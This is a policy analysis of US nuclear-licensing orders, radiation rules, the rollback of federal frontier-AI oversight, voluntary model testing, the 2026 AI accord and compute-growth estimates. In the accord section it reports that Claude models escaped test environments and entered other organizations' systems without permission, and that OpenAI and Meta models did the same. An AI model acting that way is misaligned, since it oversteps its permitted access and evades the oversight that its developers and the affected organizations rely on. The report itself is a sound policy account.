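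The White House also wanted the power plants that serve these data centers, nuclear or not, to count as defense infrastructure. That label helps officials argue that a reactor serves national security, which is how the Army and the Energy Department can approve reactors without the NRC. The label alone does not exempt a reactor from NRC licensing.

### Deadlines with a price attached

Order 14300 gives the NRC 18 months to decide on any new reactor and 12 months to decide whether an existing one may keep running. Each period starts at the first required step and pauses only when the applicant is at fault. In 2024, Congress set a 25-month limit for an easier case, a previously approved design at a site that already had a reactor.

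The order enforces the deadlines by capping the hourly fees that the NRC can collect from applicants. The White House had accused the commission of dragging out reviews to collect more. If staff reach the cap with an accident calculation still in doubt, the NRC has to pay for any further checking from its own budget. This discourages needless delay, but it also discourages staff from pursuing good questions that arise late in a review.

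Because the new deadlines require only a decision, NRC commissioners could still reject an incomplete application, provided they feel free to refuse. In January 2022, before the deadlines, the NRC rejected an application from Oklo, a company developing small reactors, because Oklo had not supplied enough information about possible accidents.

### Pressure on an independent regulator

Their freedom to do so is less secure than it was. By law, the president may remove a commissioner only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. In June 2025, three weeks after signing the orders, Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson, who had chaired the commission under Biden. Hanson said Trump had no cause. It would be difficult to prove that the dismissal changed any licensing decision, but his former colleagues learned that they could lose their jobs too.

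The White House also gained more control over the commission's rules. In February 2025 Trump had told independent agencies to send their significant regulations to the White House budget office for review, and NRC staff later explained at a public meeting how they were complying. The review delayed rules from a commission that the administration had accused of being slow. According to a tally by the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026), a think tank that supports advanced reactors, a final rule on credit ratings had been waiting for 358 days on September 1, 2026, and a proposal on reactor licensing for 46.

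Trump also ordered job cuts at the NRC, although he allowed the licensing staff to grow. He wanted to reduce the advisory committee on reactor safety to the legal minimum and focus its licensing reviews on "truly novel or noteworthy" issues. On November 12, 2026, the NRC announced a rule to limit the committee's reviews in this way, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026). The committee's chairman, Greg Halnon, supported the rule.

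The change may do little harm where the committee would have repeated an earlier review of a familiar design. But someone must decide in advance which issues are novel, and an outside committee is useful partly because it may notice a problem the staff considered routine. The NRC also adopted the change through a shortened procedure, the direct final rule, which Nuclear News' *NRC provides timeline update on rules, meeting EO deadline* (2026) describes as being for changes the agency believes are noncontroversial.

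### Test reactors without an NRC license

A reactor built to demonstrate that a design suits commercial use normally needs an NRC license, even if the Energy Department is involved. In Order 14301, Trump found that new reactors under the department's control are for research as long as they do not produce commercial electricity. The White House reasoned that the country had hardly any advanced reactors, so the tests would show whether the technology worked at all. It also relied on an Atomic Energy Act exemption for reactors built under contract with the department and "for the account of" it.

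Engineers need somewhere to test new designs, and the department's laboratories served that purpose for decades, but the legal argument is weaker when a company plans to sell the reactor it is testing. In Order 14300, signed the same day, Trump told the NRC to create a faster route to a commercial license for designs that the department or the military had already tested. A judge might ask why a test that counts toward a commercial license is not a demonstration of commercial suitability.

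The Energy Department also has to help the companies whose reactors it approves. Each applicant gets a team that includes officials with the power to approve or oppose the project, and every member reports directly to the Energy Secretary. This brings back much of the conflict of interest that Congress tried to end when it broke up the Atomic Energy Commission.

Meanwhile the department loosened its own requirements. Beyond Nuclear, a group that campaigns against nuclear power, complained in *Trump slashing reactor safety and security rules* that, to meet the July deadline, officials were cutting safety and security standards for the test reactors without public review. The Associated Press corroborated part of this complaint in July 2026, reporting that the department had already stopped requiring operators to keep radiation doses as low as reasonably achievable (McDermott (2026), in *As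 Trump boosts nuclear power*).

### Four reactors by July 4

The pilot program met its numerical goal. Trump had asked for three reactors to reach criticality, the point at which a nuclear chain reaction sustains itself, by the country's 250th birthday on July 4, 2026. The Department of Energy's *The Energy Department Continues to Deliver on President Trump’s Directive* (2026) lists four that did: Antares Nuclear's on June 4, Valar Atomics' on June 18, Deployable Energy's on June 30 and Aalo Atomics' on July 4.

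A program with a deadline, a site and officials whose job was to say what they needed produced working experiments less than a year after the department chose its first ten companies in August 2025. The department described Antares' reactor as the first new, privately developed reactor of its general type (not cooled by ordinary water) to reach criticality in the United States in more than 40 years.

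The Antares and Aalo demonstrations ran at "zero power", meaning that the chain reaction produced almost no heat, so the reactors were not working as power plants. Such a test checks the designers' calculations of how the fuel behaves. It gives little evidence of whether the cooling works at full power or how the materials hold up after years of heat and radiation. But a reactor that has barely run contains very little radioactive waste, so an accident at this stage would probably endanger few people outside the site.

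Trump had originally asked for the program's reactors to be outside the national laboratories, to show that the department could approve private projects elsewhere. But only Valar's reactor, in Utah, was outside a national laboratory. The other three were at Idaho National Laboratory.

How much these tests speed up commercial reactors depends on what the NRC accepts from them. Trump wanted the NRC to consider only risks that arise from the new commercial use, not those the department or the military had already addressed. The final rule of October 2026 is more cautious: it lets an applicant cite an earlier approval as evidence, but the applicant must still explain how that approval satisfies the NRC's own rules and account for any change in the design, the site or the hazards. A company moving from a zero-power test to a full-size plant would have many such changes to account for.

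### Rules proposed and adopted

The White House wanted the NRC to propose all its revised rules by February 2026 and make them final by November 23. The commission planned 27 sets of changes. In March its officials said they were on target for November, Nuclear News reported. But by May the NRC had finished only five sets and proposed another seven, so most had missed the February deadline.

The largest proposal was 553 pages long and covered everything from choosing a site to dismantling a plant. POWER magazine called it possibly the most consequential change to reactor licensing in a generation. On September 11 the NRC was still proposing broad changes to its licensing and oversight rules, according to Newsroom America. That left 73 days for the public to comment, the staff to reply and the White House to review the result.

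Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026) reported that the rule on earlier approvals was the first major change to reactor regulations that the NRC completed under the order. The rule drew 136 separate comments. A week after completing it, the commission adopted shorter contested hearings, which should take about a year in most cases and six months in the simplest (Newsroom America). Separate rules for licensing very small reactors in large numbers were still a proposal in October. These would suit companies that want to put several reactors beside a data center.

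### How much radiation is too much

The argument over radiation is about doses well below the legal limit. A nuclear facility may expose a member of the public to at most 100 millirem a year. A chest X-ray gives about 10 millirem, and the average American receives around 620 a year from natural and human-made sources. Operators have also had to keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable" even below the limit, a principle known as ALARA.

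ALARA is based on the linear no-threshold model, which treats every dose as harmful in proportion to its size:

extra cancer risk = dose × a constant

Scientists can measure the extra cancers caused by high doses of radiation. At low doses, any effect is hard to separate from the many cancers that people get anyway, so under the model, risk is taken to be proportional to dose all the way down to zero. The NRC has calculated that 100 millirem every year would raise a person's lifetime risk of dying of cancer from 20% to 20.35% (Pappas (2026), in *How could loosened radiation exposure rules affect public health?*). At the same ratio of risk to dose, 25 millirem a year would cause about one extra death among 1,100 people exposed for life, and 3 millirem about one among 9,500.

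The White House wrote in Order 14300 that this model lacked a "sound scientific basis" and led to irrational results, such as protecting people from doses of radiation lower than those they receive from nature. It told the NRC to reconsider both the model and ALARA. In July 2026 the commission proposed dropping ALARA but keeping the model because no alternative had enough scientific support. Operators would not have to reduce a public dose below 25 millirem a year. Between 25 and 100 millirem, they could weigh the cost of a reduction against its benefit.

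The change would matter most for small, routine releases. Plants now aim to keep the dose from their wastewater to 3 millirem a year, and under the proposal they would have to act only if it reached 25 millirem. The NRC expects actual doses to stay far below that. Amir Bahadori, a nuclear engineer at Kansas State University, told Pappas he was not sure doses would stay that low without pressure from the regulator.

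People can support the change without believing that low doses are harmless. Emily Caffrey, who teaches health physics at the University of Alabama at Birmingham, said that operators had driven doses as low as possible rather than as low as was "reasonable". Kathryn Higley, who heads the National Council on Radiation Protection and Measurements, told McDermott that a worker who puts on full protective clothing and a respirator to avoid a small dose moves more slowly and may suffer heat stress, which could do more harm than the radiation.

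Those are good reasons to define "reasonable" better, which Katy Huff, a former assistant secretary for nuclear energy, had expected the NRC to do. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists also wanted ALARA improved, and pointed out that it already allows operators to consider cost. If the NRC accepts that small doses carry small risks, it still has to decide how much should be spent on avoiding them. That decision depends on costs and on fairness to the people who live near a plant, so resolving the dispute over the model would not settle it.

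Workers could be affected more than neighbors because their limit is higher, at 5,000 millirem a year. David Richardson, a radiation epidemiologist at the University of California, Irvine, estimated that a worker who received that dose every year of a career would have an extra lifetime cancer risk of about 20%. Few workers receive that much, and the NRC says that work in high-radiation areas is expensive enough to keep doses down. But the average doses, which have been well below the limit, were recorded while ALARA was in force. Higley suggested that without ALARA the United States might need to adopt the international recommendation, an average of 2,000 millirem a year.

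The proposal would do very little to increase the supply of electricity. The NRC estimates that it would save the industry $9.53 million a year, while a single large plant can cost more than $30 billion. NRC Chairman Ho Nieh made a more modest case for it, saying clearer requirements would help companies design small reactors faster.

### Whether new designs need less checking

Many of the new reactors have safety advantages. Some rely on gravity and the natural circulation of a coolant instead of electric pumps, and small ones contain less radioactive material. A regulator could reasonably require less of a five-megawatt reactor than of a plant 200 times its size. Congress told the NRC in 2024 not to limit nuclear power unnecessarily.

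A new design has little operating history. The industry learned about many weaknesses in older reactors from decades of leaks, cracks and near misses, and there is no such record for a reactor that first ran in June 2026. Independent review matters more for a new design because the main evidence is the developer's own calculations. A simpler design should take less time to review, but the 18-month limit applies to every type of reactor, including the least familiar.

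### When the power would arrive

Little electricity from new reactors will be available by 2030, the year that advocates of speed cite most often for the AI race. The Department of Energy expects reactors that follow the test models to start producing electricity in 2027 and later, and the goal for the first Army reactor is late 2028. Most of these reactors are small, and the ten large reactors in Order 14302 only have to be under construction by 2030.

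Vogtle shows roughly how much time faster licensing can save. Its first new reactor began commercial operation in July 2023, more than 15 years after the owners applied for a license. The NRC's review took nearly four of those years. If the NRC had decided in 18 months and construction had taken just as long, the project would still have taken about 13 years. Later plants should be faster to build as builders gain experience, but a large reactor begun in 2030 and built in six years, about half the time Vogtle took, would open in 2036.

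Existing plants can help sooner. The department hopes to add 2.5 gigawatts of nuclear capacity by 2027 and 5 gigawatts by 2029, largely by getting more power from running reactors. Five gigawatts is a tenth of the new data center demand that the department assumed for 2030. The department is also supporting the restarts at Palisades and Three Mile Island. Microsoft has agreed to buy the output of the Three Mile Island reactor, now called Crane, for 20 years. The order's fixed deadlines for existing reactors could help the owners of these plants, who need prompt decisions from the NRC but do not need test reactors outside its control.

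New reactors make more sense if the competition with China lasts for decades, as it would if winning means the world keeps using American technology. A plant that opens in 2036 could supply data centers for 60 years or more. Over such a period, another year of safety review would cost a developer some sales and extra interest payments, but would be unlikely to decide which country leads in AI. A serious accident at one of the first plants could delay all the others for much longer, as happened after Three Mile Island in 1979.

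## The removal of federal AI oversight and its partial return

American developers have never needed a federal license to train or release an AI model, unlike operators of commercial nuclear reactors. In January 2025, federal oversight of frontier models consisted of a reporting requirement and a small institute that tested models when their makers agreed. Trump ended the reporting requirement on his first day in office. His administration then tried to stop states from regulating AI, and in 2026 it asked companies to accept some checks voluntarily.

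### What developers had to report

In Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023), Biden told the Commerce Department to collect information from companies building "dual-use foundation models". These are general-purpose models that could pose a serious security risk, for example by helping an amateur make a biological weapon or evading human control.

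Companies had to report their plans for training such models and how they protected the training from spies and hackers. They also had to report who held the models' weights (the numbers that determine how a trained model behaves) and how they guarded them, along with the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model do something dangerous.

Until the department wrote a better definition, the duty applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Outside estimates put GPT-4, OpenAI's best model when Biden signed the order, at about a fifth of that. The threshold was 1,000 times lower for models trained mainly on biological data such as DNA sequences.

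Owners of very large computing clusters had to report their location and power too. That threshold was a theoretical maximum of 10²⁰ operations per second, so a cluster just large enough to count could reach the training threshold in

10²⁶ ÷ 10²⁰ = 1,000,000 seconds, or about 12 days.

Real training runs reach perhaps 40% of the theoretical maximum, so the run would take about a month. A cluster of that size needed roughly 100,000 of the Nvidia chips that were standard in 2024. With cooling, they would draw somewhat more than 100 megawatts, so Biden's reporting duty started at about the data center size that Trump's Order 14318 later made eligible for faster permits.

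Biden relied on the Defense Production Act to impose these duties, as Covington's *Biden Administration Releases Artificial Intelligence Executive Order* (2023) explained. Republican critics argued that Congress had written the act to get factories producing for national defense, and that Biden was stretching it to supervise a new industry. Trump later used another part of the act to expand energy supply.

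### What was in force and what was only planned

The Commerce Department first used the power in early 2024, when it surveyed developers. In September 2024 it proposed a permanent system in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). Companies would have reported every quarter and answered the department's follow-up questions, according to Steptoe's *BIS Proposes New Reporting Requirements for Advanced AI Models and Computing Clusters*. The department had not finalized the rule when Trump took office in January 2025, so companies had a duty to report but there was no permanent system for enforcing it.

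Even if fully implemented, the system would not have let the department stop a training run or delay a release. The reporting clause only required companies to share the results of tests, although Covington described the order as requiring red-teaming. A company that ran few tests would have had few results to share, at least until the government set testing standards.

The AI Safety Institute did some of the testing itself. The Commerce Department had set it up in 2023 inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops technical standards but does not regulate companies. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give it access to major new models before and after their release. The institute and its British counterpart tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before their release.

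These agreements were voluntary. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) noted that they did not cover every frontier developer or provide for public transparency about the tests. If the institute had found a dangerous capability, it could have warned the company and other officials but could not have kept the model off the market.

### The revocation and the review

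Trump revoked Biden's AI order, Executive Order 14110, on January 20, 2025, in an order that canceled dozens of Biden's directives. He gave no separate reason for revoking the AI order and did not mention China. Republicans had already promised the repeal in their 2024 platform, arguing that Biden's order hindered innovation and imposed left-wing ideas on the technology.

The revocation removed the instruction to collect reports but did not change the Defense Production Act, so in principle a later president could have asked the Commerce Department to send a new survey without going to Congress.

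Three days later, the White House issued Order 14179, which required a review of everything agencies had done under Biden's order. The White House also asked in the order for AI systems free from "ideological bias", which concerns the content of models' answers more than catastrophic risks.

Companies training frontier models no longer had to report anything, but the review left some safeguards in place. In April 2025 the White House budget office replaced Biden's rules on the government's own use of AI, but still required agencies to test systems and assess their effects before using them for decisions with serious consequences. This kept some protection for people whose benefits depended on a federal algorithm.

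### A new name for the Safety Institute

In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He complained that people had used censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security". The center became the industry's main contact in government and took on the job of opposing foreign rules that burdened American companies.

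The renamed center could still make voluntary agreements with developers and test their models for risks involving cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons. Lutnick kept much of the institute's technical work but dropped the broader purpose its old name described. He also directed the center to evaluate foreign models, a task closely tied to the race with China. In September 2025 the center reported that agents built on a DeepSeek model were far more likely than those built on American models to obey malicious instructions hidden in their tasks.

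That information is useful to a company choosing a model. But an evaluator that must also promote American technology has a reason to look harder for faults in Chinese models, so its tests are more convincing when it publishes enough detail for others to repeat them.

### The conditions on federal land

Biden's Executive Order 14141 came closer than anything else in January 2025 to making security a condition of building AI infrastructure. It let developers lease federal land for frontier data centers and called for the Defense and Energy Departments to include several requirements in the leases, as far as the law allowed.

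Some of the demands concerned theft and foreign influence. Developers would have had to follow government-approved standards for cyber, physical and supply-chain security, which expressly covered model weights. They would also have had to tell the government who was investing in the site and the models running there, and limit the role of anyone the departments considered a security risk.

Other conditions concerned the models. A company that owned or operated a frontier data center on the land would have had to sign an agreement with the AI Safety Institute to help it assess the "national-security or other significant risks" of models developed, run or stored there. Developers would also have had to cooperate in regular government assessments of how their models affected national security.

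The departments would also have considered safety when choosing developers. Applicants had to describe their proposed frontier training and how they would secure the site, and the departments were to weigh those plans. The Defense Department was to issue rules within a year for protecting the computing hardware, with penalties for breaking them.

A company could have avoided all of these conditions by building on private land. The conditions also gave the institute no veto over a model's release, and the departments could leave out any condition they judged did not serve national security or the public interest.

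The order's oversight requirements probably never bound any developer. The departments were to choose developers by the end of June 2025, but the Energy Department announced its four chosen sites only in late July, after Trump had revoked the order. The loss of oversight would have grown with each large project later sited on federal land, such as the 10-gigawatt complex in Ohio.

In Order 14318, Trump revoked the earlier order without replacing these conditions. The White House asked for financial support to be "consistent with the protection of national security" and made leases on military bases subject to security and the protection of forces. Neither provision requires a developer to protect its model weights or let the government evaluate a model. Protecting national security can also qualify a project for faster treatment, but this imposes no duty on the developer.

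The departments can still write security terms into their own leases, because their power to set terms comes from other laws. In June 2026 Trump signed a national security memorandum directing defense, energy and intelligence officials to work with industry on data center security. The Congressional Research Service expected that this work could include information sharing and joint testing. The memorandum partly replaces Biden's security terms and could cover data centers on private land, but it depends on companies' cooperation.

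### The attempts to stop state laws

With the federal duties gone, the states became the main source of binding rules on AI. On May 22, 2025, the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have barred states for ten years from enforcing most laws regulating AI models and automated decisions. The bill contained no federal safety rules to replace the state laws.

Supporters of the moratorium cited the cost of complying with many different laws and the race with China. Two weeks before the House vote, Senator Ted Cruz, who led the effort in the Senate, chaired a hearing called "Winning the AI Race". Several technology executives testified that 50 sets of state rules would slow American companies. The moratorium is a closer fit than the Action Plan to the doctrine that Abiri criticizes, because Congress would have suspended state rules first and decided later whether to write its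 own.

Senate budget rules made it hard to include a plain ban, so senators tied the moratorium to federal broadband money. Cruz then negotiated a shorter, five-year version with Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, whose state had passed a law protecting musicians from AI imitations of their voices. Blackburn withdrew her support after critics argued that the deal's exceptions were too weak to protect children and artists. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium.

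The vote was lopsided partly because some supporters abandoned a proposal that was going to fail anyway, but the opposition was real and came from both parties. Republican governors and attorneys general had objected to losing their authority, and many people who cared little about frontier models wanted to keep laws on deepfakes, fraud or children's chatbots.

Three weeks later, the White House again proposed using federal money to influence state AI laws. In its Action Plan, it recommended that agencies consider a state's "AI regulatory climate" when awarding discretionary AI funds, and limit the funds if the state's rules might make them less effective. It also promised not to interfere with "prudent laws" that did not unduly restrict innovation. It did not define which laws were prudent or which would reduce funding, so a state legislator could not know which bill might cost the state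 a grant.

Republican leaders tried to add preemption of state AI laws to the annual defense bill late in 2025, but failed. Trump then signed Executive Order 14365, again citing the AI race. In it, he planned lawsuits against state AI laws and a federal bill to preempt them. He also told the Commerce Department to list "onerous" state laws and withhold some broadband money from states that had them, and asked two federal commissions to consider whether their existing powers could override state rules.

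The commissions would need a statute that gives them authority over the subject, and Congress had passed no general AI law. A 2023 Supreme Court ruling is also an obstacle to lawsuits claiming that state rules burden interstate commerce. The Court upheld a California law on the treatment of pigs, even though it affected farmers across the country. The same reasoning could protect a state AI law that treats local and out-of-state companies alike.

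The Justice Department's first prominent case challenged Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination, which aimed to prevent AI systems from discriminating in decisions about matters such as jobs and housing. The department joined a lawsuit by xAI against the law, Pillsbury reported. The case did not concern the most dangerous models, and a ruling against Colorado's law would not automatically cancel a state's rules on frontier safety, which rest on different facts and impose different duties.

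In March 2026 the administration published a national framework that asked Congress to preempt burdensome state laws. By early June, according to Pillsbury, a bipartisan group had released a draft bill to create federal rules and temporarily preempt some state ones. The Congressional Research Service cited a draft from the same period, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, that covered transparency, risk assessment and security testing for frontier models. These drafts offered states a better deal than the 2025 moratorium because they would have added federal duties while removing state ones.

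### Whether the country needs one rule

A frontier developer trains one model and offers it in every state. It cannot easily train a separate version for Colorado, so the strictest state may in effect decide what people in other states can use, even though they cannot vote there. A small developer may not be able to afford lawyers to follow hundreds of bills, and even two similar laws can require different reports about the same incident.

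The federal government also has better information about some of the dangers. Intelligence agencies know what foreign hackers are attempting, and the Energy Department's laboratories have classified knowledge about nuclear weapons that a state safety office could not obtain. A national rule makes more sense than 50 state ones for tests that depend on such information.

The case for removing state law first is much weaker. California's 2025 law on frontier models requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report critical incidents, and it protects employees who raise concerns. Its main threshold is 10²⁶ operations, the same as in Order 14110. New York adopted a similar law in December 2025. The two states therefore restored part of the reporting that Trump had ended, and made more of it public than Biden had required.

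Preempting these laws without replacing them would have left developers with almost no binding duties designed for frontier models. Ordinary law on fraud, negligence and product safety would still have applied, but it mostly takes effect after someone has been harmed.

Companies that dislike the patchwork of state rules have a reason to accept a federal law that replaces it, but they would lose that reason if Congress removed the patchwork first. States can also make it harder to agree on a common standard if they keep adding unusual requirements. A federal bill that matched the California and New York duties and preempted only state laws on those subjects would remove most of the cost of duplication without leaving a gap in regulation.

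The race with China adds little to the argument over timing. If differing state rules slow developers down, one adequate federal rule would fix this as well as having no rule would, except for the time developers would spend complying with it.

### The safety proposals in the Action Plan

In its Action Plan, the White House attacked "onerous" regulation but also acknowledged that developers do not fully understand how their models work. It presented this as a practical obstacle because the military cannot rely on a system whose behavior nobody can predict.

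It responded mainly with research, proposing a program under the Defense Department's research agency, with help from the renamed Safety Institute, on interpretability (finding out what happens inside a model), control and resistance to attack. It also wanted federal agencies to build better tests of AI systems, and recommended that the institute work with developers to evaluate frontier models for national security risks.

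The biosecurity proposals were easier to enforce. The White House recommended that institutions receiving federal research money use only DNA suppliers that screen orders and check their customers, and the government could withhold grants from those that didn't. Biden had already started a similar screening program under Executive Order 14110.

Most of the other proposals needed money or an agency willing to act on them, and none restored the duty to report training runs. Interpretability research could eventually improve safety more than quarterly reports would, because it might reveal dangerous behavior that existing tests miss, but officials cannot use it to learn what a company is training now.

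### The voluntary tests of June 2026

The government returned to model testing because of cyber risks. On June 2, 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). He again praised the removal of "bureaucratic constraints", but wrote that advanced AI created new national security concerns.

The National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence and helps defend government networks, works with other agencies on a classified test of a model's hacking abilities. Its director decides whether a model is capable enough to be a "covered frontier model". The developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to selected companies, such as hospitals and utilities, that need time to repair their defenses.

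Trump's test of a model's abilities could catch a danger that Biden's threshold, a count of computing operations, would miss. Better training can make a smaller model very good at hacking. But the test covers only cyber abilities, so it could miss a model that was poor at hacking but helpful to someone designing a biological virus.

Developers may decline to take part, and "up to 30 days" sets no minimum. Trump also ruled out using the order to require licensing or approval before release. The Congressional Research Service warned of gaps if major developers stayed out, the definition was too narrow, or the review was too short. It also noted a risk to developers who did participate, because a collection of sensitive details about the best models would attract spies.

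The race with China appears to have shortened the safety review. Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands On AI Oversight* (2026) described an earlier draft with a review of up to 90 days. The White House withdrew that draft on May 21, reportedly because Trump worried that it would hinder American companies in their competition with Chinese models. The version signed 12 days later kept the classified review but limited it to 30 days. No one published evidence that the United States would have lost its lead if the review had taken 60 days longer.

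The administration finished the framework by August 3 but did not disclose the document, the measures it would use or when companies would start, according to Wang's *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (2026). CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that it was still secret in September. Officials have good reason to withhold test questions that would teach people how to attack a computer, but that does not explain why they could not publish the timetable or name the companies that had joined.

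The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objected that the NSA director helps set the standard and then decides which models meet it, so nobody outside the process can catch a mistake. It proposed letting federally funded research centers with secure facilities check the assessments, and publishing the criteria for choosing the companies that get early access. The extra check would take time, but these centers already work for the agencies involved and do not depend on AI developers for money.

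The Congressional Research Service also mentioned that the administration had required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber abilities, so oversight was not always voluntary. Officials could evidently act firmly when a particular model alarmed them, but intervening case by case gives other developers little idea of how to avoid the same treatment. It also depends on officials finding out about the danger in time.

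### The Accord and the auditors

The next step followed a series of incidents at the companies. Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and entered other organizations' systems without permission. OpenAI and Meta had disclosed incidents in which models went beyond their test environments, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026).

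On September 29, 2026, Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI in general. The signatories agreed that companies training and deploying frontier models should have four layers of checks:

1. Controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its developer intends) during training and use. These should cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and stop models from entering other systems in unintended ways.
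2. An internal team that makes sure the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator who assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from both groups and oversees the repairs.

A company that followed all four would face closer scrutiny in some respects than Order 14110 required. Biden asked for information about training, security and test results, but did not require developers to hire an outside auditor or form a board committee. The first layer also covers alignment, which had largely disappeared from federal policy after January 2025.

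Trump called the Accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The text mentions that Congress or regulators might later turn the measures into law. Amodei called it only "a start", while Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Both had signed the document, but they disagreed about whether it should lead to regulation.

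On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems, according to Basu. If that is right, internal checks may not be enough, because OpenAI already had employees who noticed the danger and needed someone with the power to make executives act. The board committee could do that if its members are independent in practice and hear about the warnings.

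Gold (2026) reported in *White House’s AI task force gets to work* that the government's AI task force adopted its charter in October. On December 3 the task force met the six companies, with SpaceX now representing xAI, and announced the first deadlines. The companies agreed to form their internal teams, hire outside auditors and publish a timetable for technical controls by December 31, 2026. They committed to minimum internal standards for those controls by January 31, 2027.

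The wording is softer for the fourth layer: the companies only "will aim" to have an independent board committee meet by the end of January, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the companies also set no date by which the auditors must finish. A company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract and receive its first audit much later.

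An auditor also needs standards to audit against. Accountants check a public company's books against published rules, and since 2002 a federal board has inspected the accountants. The six AI companies are writing their own minimum standards, and nobody inspects their auditors, so two companies could pass audits of very different strictness. Regular meetings among the signatories might produce common standards, and a frank auditor could still find problems that employees had missed or kept quiet about.

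### What returned and what did not

The table compares the federal arrangements of January 2025 with those of early December 2026. It leaves out state laws.

| Subject | January 2025 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Large training runs | Compulsory reports to the Commerce Department; quarterly rule only proposed | No general reporting duty; developers may ask whether a model counts as covered |
| Results of safety tests | Compulsory reports on several dangers | Voluntary government access, with a classified test of cyber abilities |
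| Protection of model weights | Compulsory reports; security standards planned for federal sites | Voluntary cooperation on data center security |
| Large computing clusters | Compulsory reports of location and power | No replacement in the 2026 order or the Accord |
| Government testing before release | Voluntary, with OpenAI and Anthropic | Voluntary, for up to 30 days under the June order |
| Evaluation agreements on federal land | Planned as a condition of leases | Not required by Order 14318 |
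| Internal safety team | Not required | Voluntary promise, due December 31, 2026 |
| Outside auditor | Not required | Voluntary promise, due December 31, 2026 |
| Board oversight | Not required | Voluntary aim, first meeting by January 31, 2027 |

The new promises cover more of what happens inside a company, but the government has lost the right to regular information from every developer above a threshold. The Accord does not bind developers that did not sign it, and a signatory can withdraw without breaking a regulation. The promises may still change behavior, because a company that ignores a public commitment risks its reputation and could face claims that it misled customers or investors.

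Under the construction program, federal officials can publish a data center's permit schedule, help finance it and lease it land without learning how much computing power it will contain. Order 14110 would have required the owner to report that computing power once the cluster was large enough, even if the data center was on private land and needed no federal permit.

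## How faster data center construction affects AI risk

How dangerous an AI model is depends on how its developer trains, tests and guards it. A data center's permits, such as a wetland permit, affect only when and where its computers start running. Faster construction could still change the risk in three ways. Developers could train stronger models sooner, leaving researchers and legislators less time to prepare for them. Builders in a hurry might leave a site easier to break into. More of the world's compute would be in the United States, which supporters of fast construction count as a safety benefit.

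### How much extra compute

If frontier compute grows by a factor of g each year and every data center opens m months early, then on any given date developers have g^(m/12) times the compute they would otherwise have had. For example, if compute quadruples every year and data centers open three months early, developers have 4^(3/12), or about 1.4, times as much compute.

That figure is too high for the federal shortcuts, because they reach only some data centers. If they reach a share s of capacity, the industry as a whole has

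1 + s × (g^(m/12) − 1)

times as much compute. With s at 10%, the 1.4 shrinks to 1.04.

Nobody seems to have measured s. A tenth is a guess, and a quarter is probably too high, because most data centers are on private land and need mainly state and local permits. Three months is also a guess, since few projects have used the shortcuts so far. The permitting law of December 2026 could raise both numbers.

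The growth rate is better known, although it depends on the measure. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the computing behind AI, estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Total AI chip capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. New capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You) reports that spending on compute is growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI.

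| What is growing | g | Three months early, all capacity | A quarter of capacity | A tenth of capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New capacity added each quarter | 2.5 | 1.26 | 1.06 | 1.03 |
| Total capacity of AI chips | 3.3 | 1.35 | 1.09 | 1.03 |
| Anthropic's spending on compute | 4 | 1.41 | 1.10 | 1.04 |
| Compute for training frontier models | 5 | 1.50 | 1.12 | 1.05 |

With g at 4, the industry reaches each level of compute about 11 days sooner if a tenth of capacity is affected, and about 26 days sooner if a quarter is.

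Faster construction can affect one developer more than the average suggests. Epoch AI found that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, so a record-breaking site that opens three months early gives its user about 1.35 times as much compute in one place. The largest site in Epoch AI's data, which Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, has the computing capacity of roughly 700,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Running at 40% of its theoretical maximum, the site could repeat the largest training run Epoch AI had on record, for xAI's Grok 4, in about three weeks. The complex planned for Pike County, Ohio, which is in FAST-41, would have about nine times as much power as New Carlisle.

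The estimate leaves out the supply of chips. If chipmakers are already selling everything they can make, a data center that opens early mostly takes chips from another site. The shortcuts would then change who gets the compute and where, but hardly change the total. Money seems to be less of a limit, since Hutcheson (2026), in *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?*, concluded from Anthropic's build-out that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle.

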